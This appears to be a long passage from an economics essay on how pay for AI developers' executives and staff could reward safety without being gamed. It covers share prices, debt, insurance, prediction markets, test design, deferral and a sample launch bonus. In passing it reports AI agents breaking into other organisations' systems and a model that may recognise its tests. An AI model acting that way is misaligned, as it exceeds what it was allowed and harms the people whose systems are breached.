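The owners' loss also differs from what victims could collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash in October at $131 billion. Its listing and a private share sale then raised over $100 billion more. These sums total less than a fifth of the $1.5 trillion valuation, and much of the rest is profit that investors expect in the future. A disaster could wipe out those expectations and ruin the shareholders while leaving victims a much smaller sum to claim against.

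Owners bear the cost of smaller harms if a court, a regulator or angry customers make the company pay. But share prices move for so many other reasons that this cost is hard to detect. If an executive removes a 1% chance that her company will go bankrupt this year, and traders notice, her work should add about 1% to the year's return. If the return otherwise varies by about 40 percentage points from year to year, a board would need about 9,900 years of returns to detect her contribution with the same chances of error as in the 91-year test of incident rates.

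### How investors reacted in 2026

In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a test in May. *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026) found no reaction in the shares of its parent company, Alphabet. Investors may have judged correctly that the breaches would cost Alphabet almost nothing, but that is little evidence of how serious the breaches were for the three companies.

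Only a huge loss would also produce a visible reaction in the share price. If a company is worth $3 trillion and its shares typically move 1.5% a day, an analyst would usually want to see a move about twice that size, 3% or $90 billion, before ruling out an ordinary fluctuation.

Anthropic's shares fell sharply on 24 November. Before US markets opened that morning, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. The shares lost as much as 13% during the day, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). They closed down 6.6%, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4%, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026). The gap of 5.2 percentage points was worth about $80 billion.

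The gap between Anthropic's share-price move and the Nasdaq's is not a reliable measure of how much the staff's fears affected the shares. To isolate the effect of a piece of news, an analyst has to know how the shares normally move with the market, and Anthropic's had traded on only three earlier days. If they normally move twice as much as the Nasdaq, the gap shrinks to 3.8 points.

According to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026), technology shares also fell broadly, and a filing late the previous day showed that Dario Amodei had sold more than $280 million of his stock. One analyst told Inquisitr that investors were putting their money into other companies, but Inquisitr considered the cause unclear.

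Even if the report on staff fears caused some of the fall, investors may have been worried about revenue rather than harm. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) described lost revenue as the core risk, because a company earns nothing from a model it holds back. On that reading, the shares fell because investors expected Anthropic to be careful. An executive paid in shares would lose money either way, and her board could not tell from the price whether investors were reacting to danger or to caution.

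Comparing a developer's share price with its rivals' can still mismeasure the effect of an incident, because one company's news can also move other companies' shares, as Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns. Suppose a developer's shares fall 5% after an incident. If customers switch to its rivals and their shares rise 2%, the incident seems to have cost the developer 7 percentage points. If investors instead expect stricter rules for everyone and the rivals' shares fall 3%, it seems to have cost only 2 points. A bonus based on share performance relative to rivals would contain the same error.

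OpenAI has no daily share price to study. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Between the two valuations, its agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Investors didn't abandon the company, but the 64% rise doesn't show that they ignored the break-ins, because nobody can observe what the valuation would have been without the incidents. If the incidents had reduced it by 10%, it would otherwise have been about $1.56 trillion. The $1.4 trillion was also a price under discussion with a small number of investors, who would have been weighing OpenAI's growth and new models as well as the incidents.

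*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) calculated that shares in five US financial firms lost an average of 21.04% in the short term after AI incidents, beyond what would normally be expected. If AI developers' shares reacted as strongly, paying executives in equity would give them a powerful reason to prevent incidents. But an average of five firms can depend on a single one. A fall of 85% at one firm and 5% at each of the other four would give almost the same result. AI developers' shares may also react differently from those of financial firms.

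### What investors know about AI risks

Traders can act only on what they can find out. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies that had supplied or used the systems. In half of the cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents.

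Filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Differences in how much companies disclose cannot fully explain this gap, because it also appeared within a single company. Alphabet had warned in advance about the type of risk behind 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks companies face, not the harm that other people bear. Share prices also leave out much of the harm to people outside the company.

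Investors may have known about these incidents, since the researchers took them from public databases that rely on news coverage. Disclosure also improved, as the share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the matching was generous, because a general sentence about AI making mistakes could count as a warning.

Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the AI risk behind it. Perhaps investors had already marked the shares down. But if disclosure mainly protects the company from lawsuits, its lawyers could soften the next fall in the share price by disclosing the risk, without any change to the company's AI systems.

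Disclosure can change behaviour in some industries. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Investors can compare mine operators because injuries are frequent enough, but comparing AI developers on rare failures is much harder.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to build daily measures of news about four types of AI risk, then tested across the whole market whether shares that were more sensitive to each type earned different returns. Only the misinformation measure had a reliable effect. Shares that rose most with it earned 0.49% to 0.57% more a month than those at the other extreme, or about 6% to 7% a year.

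That measure peaked mainly when the *Journal* covered AI laws and government policy, so Shen thinks it reflects uncertainty about regulation. News about AI systems failing didn't produce a usable measure. This doesn't prove that investors ignore such failures, because the test looks for risks that affect many companies at once. Investors can protect themselves against one company's accident by owning shares in others, which is why the test leaves such risks out, but the expected cost of the accident can still lower that company's share price. Even so, the study gives a board no reason to think it could use a stock-market index of AI risk to judge how well its engineers contain their models.

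### Pay linked to debt

Lenders gain little when a company does unusually well, but can lose most of their money when it fails. Linking an executive's pay to the value of the company's debt therefore gives her a stronger reason to keep the company from failing.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and owes $90 billion, which leaves $10 billion for its shareholders. It can take a gamble with an 80% chance of gaining $10 billion and a 20% chance of losing $60 billion. On average the gamble loses $4 billion. But the shareholders have an 80% chance of owning $20 billion and a 20% chance of owning nothing, so their stake is worth $16 billion on average, $6 billion more than before. The lenders lose $10 billion on average. An executive with 1% of the shares expects to gain $60 million from the gamble. If she also holds 1% of the debt, she expects to lose $40 million overall, so she has a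 reason to refuse.

In *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (2015), Bolton, Mehran and Shapiro propose basing bank executives' pay partly on the credit default swap spread, the yearly price of insuring a company's debt against default. If insuring $1 billion of debt costs $5 million a year, the spread is 0.5%, and a bonus could shrink as the spread rises. Their evidence suggests that markets expect debt-like pay to reduce risk at financial firms. They also warn that such a plan may not appeal to shareholders, who profit when lenders or a deposit insurer charge the bank too little for its risks.

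The idea suits banks because they borrow most of their money, so it suits a developer with little debt much less. If a company has $1 trillion in assets and owes $10 billion, its lenders lose nothing until a disaster destroys more than $990 billion. Anthropic has so far relied mostly on investors' money, and Mowshowitz says the notes behind its large reported loss have in effect already become shares. But Amodei told CNBC, according to The Korea Times, that the company hopes to reach an investment-grade credit rating and would like to use debt in the future.

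If Anthropic borrows heavily, its credit spread may mostly reflect whether it can pay for computing. The company has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. Holding back a dangerous model would reduce the revenue it needs to meet them, so the spread could rise and the executive's bonus could fall. The risk of a disaster would also raise the spread, but perhaps not by much. If the yearly chance of a disaster that bankrupts the company is 0.1%, and lenders would lose 60% of their money, that risk adds only 0.06 percentage points. Lenders, like shareholders, can lose only what they put in.

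### Insurance premiums

Unlike a trader, an insurer can ask to see a company's records before setting a price. Suppose an insurer offers to cover up to $1 billion of harm to outsiders and thinks the chance of a full claim is 1% a year. It will charge $10 million a year plus its costs and profit. If the developer improves its containment and the insurer's estimate falls to 0.5%, the developer saves about $5 million a year, and its board could pass some of that on to the people who did the work.

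The board would have to compare premiums for the same policy. Otherwise an executive could halve the premium by buying half as much cover, or lower it by agreeing that the company will pay the first $200 million of any claim. Premiums also change when insurers suffer losses elsewhere or compete harder for customers.

#### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else will pay for its accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurer, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh moral hazard. An insurer can charge safer clients less, require clients to pay part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. Car insurers also jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect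 people in a crash.

Insurers have also underpriced policies to win customers, and have encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. A bonus for a low premium would reward an executive for finding such an insurer.

The paper considers its approach most promising for large, rare accidents that hurt people who are not the company's customers, since they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. One example is an AI model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face a year later, though the paper limits this category to harm above $100 million.

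Developers have little reason to insure against the largest accidents because, for harm on that scale, they are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for all of it. A developer worth $1 trillion would never pay the last $9 trillion of a $10 trillion claim, so it gains nothing by insuring that part. The paper therefore argues that governments would have to make cover compulsory. The developer would then pay for some of the risk every year through its premium, before any disaster bankrupts it. Studies of environmental damage cited in the paper have found that judgment-proof companies take less care and that compulsory insurance can help.

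But every policy has a limit, and the premium doesn't reflect harm above it. If the law required $100 billion of cover, a 1% chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster would add about $1 billion to the yearly premium, although the expected harm would be $100 billion. Similarly, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the US nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that this cap does nothing to limit the harm itself. The paper also cites research showing that insurers and credit rating agencies increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not just by whether they meet the regulations. A premium can therefore reflect an operator's conduct even when there have been no accidents.

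The insurance paper's preferred solution is a single specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. This insurer might learn a great deal about the developers' safety. But no competitor would correct its mistakes, so its premium would be more like an auditor's opinion than a market price. If it were a mutual, the developers might also use their ownership to influence how it rated them.

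A board can base pay on an insurance premium only if an insurer sells the policy. The same paper says insurers typically exclude catastrophic risks and that a specialised AI insurer is unlikely to emerge without government action. In October 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) still described commercial cover for AI catastrophes as something that might become available.

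#### Making developers liable for each other

Friedman proposes that if one developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the others should pay the rest, each according to how risky it is. Suppose one of six developers, each worth $1 trillion, has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Under this rule, the owners of all six could lose a total of $6 trillion, so their combined expected loss rises from $10 billion to $60 billion.

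The company creating the risk would still bear only $10 billion of the $60 billion, so its share price would be no better as a measure of safety. The other $50 billion would fall on its rivals, giving them a strong reason to demand outside audits or to set up a mutual insurer that charged the riskiest member more.

Friedman suggests that the law measure risk with a formula based on inputs such as computing power, revenue from AI and the number of parameters in a company's models (the numerical values a model learns in training). These inputs reflect the size of the business, so two equally large developers would owe the same amount even if one had much better safeguards, and an executive could reduce her company's share only by shrinking the company. Friedman acknowledges that the plan also needs courts that reliably hold developers liable.

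### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. A price of 20 cents suggests that traders give the event about a 20% chance. Mowshowitz used such markets to estimate that Anthropic, which was not yet publicly traded, lost about 4% of its value after it reported its third-quarter revenue. A contract can also cover a safety event, such as a developer's agents breaking into another organisation's systems next year. The developer's board could pay its executives more when that contract's price is low.

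A market on such a narrow question might attract few traders, which would make the price cheap to move. Suppose the contract trades at 20 cents, the true probability is 20%, and an executive will receive $1 million if the price is below 10 cents on the day her bonus is set. Other traders are offering to buy 200,000 contracts at prices between 20 and 10 cents, averaging 15. She sells to all of them through a friend's account and collects $30,000. On average she will pay out $40,000, so the manipulation costs her about $10,000.

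If someone pushed the price down in a larger market, other traders would see a bargain and buy until it recovered. Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested this kind of correction in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). They rewarded half of the traders for pushing the price up. Those traders offered higher prices, but the others adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was as accurate as one without manipulators.

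The traders in that experiment each had a useful clue about the right price. In a market on a developer's security, most people with useful clues work for the developer. If it bans them from trading, the price depends on outsiders who know much less. If it lets them trade, an engineer could bet on a break-in and then do nothing to prevent it.

Whoever settles the contract also has to decide whether a break-in happened. OpenAI's agent accessed non-public files on the Medicare portal, but that might not count as one. The contract also pays nothing if a break-in never becomes public, so a developer could lower the contract's price by monitoring its agents less, just as it could lower an incident count.

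Bets on catastrophe have a further problem, because the winners may be unable to collect. A trader who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy civilisation has no reason to pay 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 only if it does, so the price could stay close to zero even if every trader were worried.

Prices are also unreliable for unlikely disasters that people would survive. Suppose a trader sells a contract for 3 cents that pays $1 if a disaster happens within a year. She has to set aside the other 97 cents in case she loses, and earns about 3.1% on it if the disaster doesn't happen. If a bank pays 4%, she would rather leave her money there, so the contract may stay at 3 cents even if the disaster is impossible. A market that pays interest on deposits avoids this problem. Without that interest, a board couldn't tell from the price whether a developer had no chance of a disaster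 or a 3% chance.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Who can check the number | Who can move it without improving safety, and at what cost | Which harms it covers | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score | Anyone with the model, the test and the scoring rule | The developer's staff, sometimes in a few days | Those the testers thought to try | Before release |
| Audit finding | Anyone with the same records, if it concerns procedure; experts may disagree if it concerns safety | The developer, by choosing a lenient auditor or writing vaguer rules | Those within the auditor's remit and access | Usually once a year |
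| Share price | Anyone | Executives, by raising revenue or delaying bad news; moving it by trading is expensive | Those that cost shareholders money, up to the value of the company | Every trading day, once investors know |
| Insurance premium | Anyone with the policy | The company, by buying less cover or withholding information | Accidents the policy covers, up to its limit | When the company renews the policy |
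| Prediction market price | Anyone | Any trader, cheaply if few others take part | The event in the question, if it becomes public and the winners can collect | Continuously, though the answer may take years |

The share price is the easiest number to check, but it leaves out most of the harm from a catastrophe. An expert's judgement of whether a model is safe is much closer to what a board wants to know, but an arbitrator could do little with it. Evaluations fall between the two, because they test the model directly but only someone with access to the model can repeat them.

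The trade-off varies by question. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests, a bonus based on the model's test score would have fallen, even though withholding the model was careful. A bonus based on the company's value might have fallen too, because of lost revenue. A bonus for acting on test results would have paid out, since an auditor could have confirmed from dated records that the model failed its test and that the company then withheld it. The auditor could not have proved how dangerous the model was.

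## Designs that make safety incentives harder to manipulate

The damage a safety score can do in a bonus plan depends on how much money is tied to it, who runs the test, when the company pays, and how a failure affects the rest of the bonus. A board can change all of these without finding a better measure.

### Giving the score less weight

Suppose a board wants each team's bonus to match how safe the team's work is, but it sees only a test score that the team can inflate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that the board should base bonuses less strongly on the score than the data seem to justify.

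In their illustration, nobody games the scores at first, and a one-point difference in scores goes with a one-point difference in what the board cares about. A naive board would give the score a weight of 1. Teams would then inflate their scores, making them less reliable. If the board kept re-estimating the relationship and adjusting the weight, it might settle at 0.7. The best weight is lower still, perhaps 0.6, because a lower weight gives teams less reason to inflate their scores.

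A simple version of the model shows how much this helps. Let safety and gaming ability vary independently across teams, each with a variance of 1, and let the score equal safety plus w × gaming ability, where w is the weight. The average squared error in the bonuses is then:

error = (1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences in safety, and the second is the error from paying for gaming.

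| Weight on the score | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 |
| 1 (ignore the gaming) | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (keep adjusting to new data) | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best weight) | 0.29 |

Most of the improvement comes from noticing the gaming at all. Going from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the error by only about 9%.

The lower weight is also hard to keep. At 0.59 staff do less gaming, so the data would then justify a weight of 0.74, and the board will be tempted to raise it. Staff who expect that will go on gaming, so the board needs to commit in advance to keeping the weight fixed for several years. Frankel and Kartik look only at how accurately rewards match the people who receive them, and treat all manipulation as wasted effort. Their result doesn't show whether a smaller bonus would also lead staff to do less safety work.

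### Tests that staff can't prepare for

The engineers in the 500-request example could pass in four days because they knew the wording of the test. An outside evaluator could instead write 5,000 new requests and draw 500 of them at random after the team hands over the final model. Training the model on the old wording would then do little to help it pass.

The evaluator can also choose at random what to test. Suppose a model has four possible weaknesses, each of which takes three weeks to fix, and she has time to test for only one. If she announces which one in advance, the manager can secure the bonus with three weeks' work. If she draws it at random after the work is finished, the manager needs twelve weeks' work to be certain of the bonus, and three weeks' work gives only a 25% chance. Frankel and Kartik cite research by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on how random rewards can reduce gaming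 when people have several tasks. Unannounced repeat readings were part of the scheme that led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report more honestly.

Random tests make staff pay depend partly on luck. If a test checks one of four weaknesses at random, a manager who has fixed three still has a 25% chance of losing her whole incentive payment, and she may want higher pay to accept that risk.

Using a secret test can also expose it to the developer. If an evaluator sends her requests to a model on the developer's computers, they end up in the developer's logs, and she can't safely use them again. Running the model somewhere that staff can't see would solve this, but it requires a great deal of access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) says that Anthropic and OpenAI are giving embedded evaluators less than the promised employee-like access, partly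 to protect intellectual property. Even if staff can't see a test, the model may still recognise it.

Testing at random times suits work that has to be done well all year, such as monitoring. If a company always stages its practice break-in during the last week of June, it can put its best people on duty that week. With a random date, it has to be ready every week. But responders may mistake a real attack for a drill.

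### Judgement alongside numbers

A supervisor can notice that a model passed its test by refusing almost everything, or that an engineer spent a month on a danger that no test covers. In their 1994 paper on subjective performance measures, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found that a formula and a discretionary bonus can sometimes work together when neither would work alone.

They also found that a good formula can make a discretionary bonus impossible. Suppose a developer promises a researcher $200,000 if her supervisor judges that she has done well. Keeping such promises preserves the staff's trust, which is worth $30,000 a year to the company. At an interest rate of 10%, that is worth $300,000 in total, so the company does better by paying the bonus. Now suppose it introduces a formula bonus that would get much of the same work done even without that trust. Trust then adds only $15,000 a year,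 or $150,000 in total, which is less than the $200,000 bonus, so the company would gain by breaking its promise.

Supervisors have favourites and interests of their own, and boards can be lenient. According to A&O Shearman's *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026), Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's largest sovereign wealth fund, complains that boards often make share-award targets less rigorous by using their discretion to rebalance them partway through.

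One remedy is to let the reviewer reduce the formula's result but never raise it, and to choose a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. She could still fail to use this power, as Transocean's pay committee did when it left half of the 2010 safety award in place. Requiring her to explain her decision in writing, whether or not she makes a cut, would at least let an auditor check her reasons later.

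### Paying later and taking money back

Safety failures often come to light after bonuses have been paid. Bank regulators have used three tools to address the same problem since the financial crisis. Deferral holds back part of a bonus for several years, malus lets the bank cancel the part it is holding, and clawback lets it recover money already paid.

In October 2025, the UK loosened its rules on deferring bonuses for "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period to four years for all of them. It had been seven years for some senior managers. The policy also reduced the share of a bonus that banks must defer. On a £1 million bonus, banks previously had to defer 60%, or £600,000. They must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, which comes to £468,000.

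The regulator wanted to make UK banks more competitive, and it also had data on how long problems take to surface. In recent years, 70% of bad outcomes from risk-taking had surfaced within four years of the decision, but less than half had within three. Banks can release the deferred money in stages, and with equal yearly payments a senior manager would have received three quarters of it by the end of the third year, before most of the problems had surfaced.

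Two other parts of the rules would be useful to an AI developer. Banks should freeze payments to anyone under investigation, and they have to consider cutting the pay of managers higher up. If an engineer skipped a test to meet a deadline, the executive who set the deadline could lose pay too.

#### Evidence on behaviour

Laboratory experiments suggest that malus can make people more careful. In *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018) found that people took more risk when a bonus rewarded gains without penalising losses, and that malus reduced this risk-taking. The effect was much weaker when participants also had to hit a performance target to get a bonus. In a second experiment with 253 people, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that malus was also much less effective when bonuses depended on beating one's peers. Malus may therefore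 have little effect if a developer adds it to a bonus for launching before a rival.

Evidence from real banks is more limited. Ten years after the rules came in, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) still described evidence of the rules' effect on pay and behaviour as limited. Some research linked the rules to lower risk at banks. But the UK and the EU had also capped bonuses relative to salaries, and for the top executives whom the cap affected most, pay shifted from bonuses to salaries, which leaves a bank with less pay it can cancel after a failure.

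Theoretical support for deferred pay and clawback is mixed. In *Bankers pay and excessive risk*, Thanassoulis and Tanaka model risks that are excessive for society but not for shareholders, which is also the worry about AI developers. They find that equity and deferred pay don't correct such risks, even when the pay is linked to debt, but malus and clawback can. In Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, moderate deferral reliably makes a manager more careful only if she could get a good job elsewhere, and strict deferral makes her less careful. Leading AI researchers have excellent offers elsewhere, so moderate deferral might work for them, although the paper is about banks.

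#### Long vesting without a target

American investors have recently become more willing to accept share awards that vest over a long period without performance targets. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises large investors on how to vote, had expected companies to tie most of their executives' share awards to such targets. A&O Shearman reports that ISS dropped this expectation in November 2025 and now looks favourably on awards that vest over at least five years, or over four years if the executive must then keep at least 75% of the after-tax shares for another year.

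A developer could use the new policy to replace revenue targets with a five-year wait, which would remove the pressure those targets create. But without a safety condition, the executive would still lose only what other shareholders lose from an accident.

#### When deferral comes too late

All of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the summer of 2026 came to light within a few months, so deferring pay for even one year would have covered them. The effects of a model's theft might take much longer to appear. Suppose a launch carries a 5% chance of a serious accident, with 2% in the first four years and 3% later. An executive with $1 million held back for four years expects to lose $20,000 from the risk, compared with $50,000 if the deferral covered the whole period. She also has a reason to keep a problem quiet until the four years are over.

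Clawback can reach further back. Regulators planned clawback periods of up to ten years for UK bankers, according to City AM's *Bank of England*. But to recover money from a former employee, a company has to find her and win the case, and she may already have spent the money.

Neither cancelling an executive's deferred shares nor recovering cash from her works well against an accident that destroys the company. The shares would already be worthless, so cancelling them would take nothing more from her. Any cash that creditors recovered would be tiny compared with the harm, because she, like the company, would have too few assets to pay for it.

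### Safety as points or as a condition

Many bonus plans make safety a share of the total score. If that share is 20%, an executive who fails completely on safety keeps 80% of her bonus, and good revenue can make up the rest. If the plan instead makes safety a condition of the bonus, failing on safety cancels the whole bonus. The table shows both designs for a target bonus of $1 million.

| Results | Safety worth 20% of the points | Safety as a condition |
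|---|---|---|
| Safety and revenue both on target | $1 million | $1 million |
| Complete safety failure, revenue on target | $800,000 | Nothing |
| Complete safety failure, revenue score of 125% | $1 million | Nothing |

A condition also deters violations that the company will probably miss. Suppose skipping a check would add $50,000 to the revenue part of the bonus. The points plan deters the executive only if the company has at least a 25% chance of catching her, while the condition deters her at a chance of about 5%.

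The second laboratory experiment gives some support for attaching conditions to bonuses. Participants took less risk when they could receive a bonus only if their team avoided a loss, even when they were competing with their peers. However, they could not hide a loss, whereas a developer's staff may be able to hide an incident to protect a shared bonus.

A condition also makes the whole bonus depend on whether an event counts as a failure. Executives will argue over that classification, and a board that doesn't want to cancel a colleague's bonus may define failure so narrowly that it never happens. Conditions therefore work best for conduct that records can confirm or rule out, such as releasing a model before its tests were complete. A smaller deduction is easier to defend when a test score is doubtful.

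### Paying for staff, computing power and delays

A board could tie incentive pay to the resources a company puts into safety instead of trying to measure safety itself. Resources are easier to check and depend less on luck, but a company can spend a great deal on safety research and learn nothing useful.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders can count computing power, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research, and good safety research can also make models more capable. If bonuses depended on meeting the 20% pledge, managers would have a strong incentive to classify borderline projects as safety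 research.

The pledge also covered a fixed amount of computing power. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 20% of the original amount would be only 1.25% of the total after two years, but a bonus for keeping the pledge would still pay in full.

Gan finds that safety research does more good if it comes early, because it then reduces more of the later danger. In one scenario, moving computing power from serving customers to safety research, with more of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These figures rest on assumed risks. Gan also assumes that the computing power produces useful knowledge, which a bonus for using it on safety research could not guarantee.

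#### Anthropic's commitments of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced voluntary measures at Anthropic, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents as first steps towards rules he would like to see in law. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

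Nothing suggests that Anthropic manipulated these figures, or that anyone's bonus depended on them. If bonuses did depend on inputs like these, staff could raise the numbers with little effort.

| Input | What records could confirm | A cheap way to raise the number |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of delay | When training started | Plan an unrealistically early start, then postpone it |
| Staff moved to safety | Job titles and managers | Give people new titles for much the same work |
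| Security issues fixed | Closed entries in a log | Split one issue into several, or fix trivial ones first |
| Computing power for safety | Hours of chip use | Label other research as safety research |

The amount of progress lost in a week of delay also varies. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, six weeks of work produces about as much progress as twelve weeks did the year before. But Anthropic did not stop all work. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale work will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

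Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. An auditor could check this with two dates, so it would make a good bonus condition, but the dates wouldn't show whether 14 days is long enough to find a serious problem. Amodei's promise to extend the training delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January is closer to what a board would want to reward, but the company itself would judge that progress.

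### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Most people who judge whether a developer's models are safe own shares in the developer. If an evaluator holds $1.5 million in stock and her warning leads to a delay that lowers the share price by 4%, she loses $60,000. Some AI safety advocates therefore want developers to pay evaluators entirely in cash.

A delay doesn't always lower the share price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced a delay, although they were already recovering from a sharp fall the week before. Investors may have welcomed the delay or been reacting to something else. An evaluator who expects to lose money from a delay still has a conflict of interest, even if she is wrong.

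Paying these evaluators in cash instead of stock would be cheap. If OpenAI had 30 of them, each receiving $1.5 million a year in stock, the switch would cost $45 million a year, about 1% of the $4.4 billion that the company's stock pay cost in one year. The company would also have to buy out the shares the evaluators already held, or their conflict of interest would last for years.

One argument for letting people who give safety warnings keep their shares is that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it loses money by doing so. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone who is paid as they are. But a company with a sound process would act on the evidence whether or not the person presenting it had lost money.

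Evaluators' pay may also matter less than who takes the job. Developers tend to attract people who already believe building advanced AI is worthwhile, and managers choose which of them become evaluators. Someone who is convinced her employer is more careful than its rivals may approve a doubtful launch even if she has no shares. Paying her in cash instead of shares doesn't change her beliefs or her wish for a promotion. It also doesn't help if she reports to an executive with a large shareholding who can overrule her.

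### A plan for one launch

The product manager in the original example would receive $200,000 if her model passed the 500-request test before 1 March. A better plan could keep the $200,000 and drop the date:

- Her supervisor awards up to $180,000 for how well she manages the product over the year, whenever it launches.
- She earns the other $20,000 if her team fixes reported weaknesses within 30 days and an outsider confirms the fixes.
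- An outside evaluator tests the final model with 500 new requests. The result affects the launch but not the bonus.
- A senior evaluator, paid in cash, decides whether the model can launch. An executive can overrule the decision only by writing to the board.
- The manager loses the whole bonus, and the shares due to vest that year, if she releases the model without approval, withholds a test result, or fails to report a serious incident within 48 hours of the first alert.
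- The company pays half of the bonus after the year ends and the other half in a single payment four years later.

In late January, the model complies with nine of the requests. The four-day fix would now probably fail on the new requests, and the three-month repair would not cost the manager her bonus.

She still owns shares. Suppose they are worth $1.5 million, $375,000 of which vests this year, and an early launch would raise their price by 5%. Launching without approval would earn her $75,000. If she could lose only her bonus, she would expect to gain whenever the chance of being caught was below 37.5%. Because she could also lose the shares vesting this year, that threshold falls to about 13%.

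#### Where the manager would push

She might first exploit the definition of "release". If it means general sale, she could give the model to 5,000 customers in February and call it a "preview". If the company instead defines release as any use by outsiders, she could still let all of its own staff use the model, even though some of the worst incidents of 2026 began inside developers.

The manager could also change the model after the test and call the change a minor update. Requiring the launched model to match the tested one exactly would prevent this, but every urgent repair would then require a new test. If the evaluator has no guaranteed time for testing, she could hand over the model on a Friday and ask for a decision by Monday. The 48-hour rule gives her a reason to want fewer alerts, so another team should control the monitoring.

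The $180,000 is a bigger weakness. If her supervisor's bonus depends on revenue, he may decide that a manager who missed the March deadline has managed the product badly. She would then still be under pressure to meet the deadline, even though no contract mentions it. Applying the same conditions to him would help, as the UK rules do for senior bankers.

Even if the company cancels her bonus, it could give her a special award a few months later. A&O Shearman reports that 29.4% of S&P 500 companies made one-time awards in 2026, up from 15.8% in 2016. The plan should forbid awards that replace a cancelled bonus, though a generous promotion would be harder to forbid. A rival that wants to hire her can also offer to replace the deferred half, so she would lose little by leaving before a problem came to light.

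### The case for flat pay

Every fix makes the plan longer and gives the manager another definition to argue about. A simpler answer is to add the $200,000 to her salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for flat pay applies here, because the careful work that matters most is the hardest to measure. Test results would also be better evidence, since her pay would not depend on them.

Flat pay removes the reward for manipulating a safety measure, but also a penalty for recklessness. The table compares what the manager could gain and lose in each case, assuming an early launch raises the share price by 5%.

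| Pay | Gain from rushing the launch | Pay at risk if she breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original launch bonus | $275,000 | None specified |
| The plan above | $75,000 | About $575,000 |
| Flat salary, with shares | $75,000 | Future pay, if the company dismisses her |
| Flat salary, without shares | Nothing | Future pay, if the company dismisses her |

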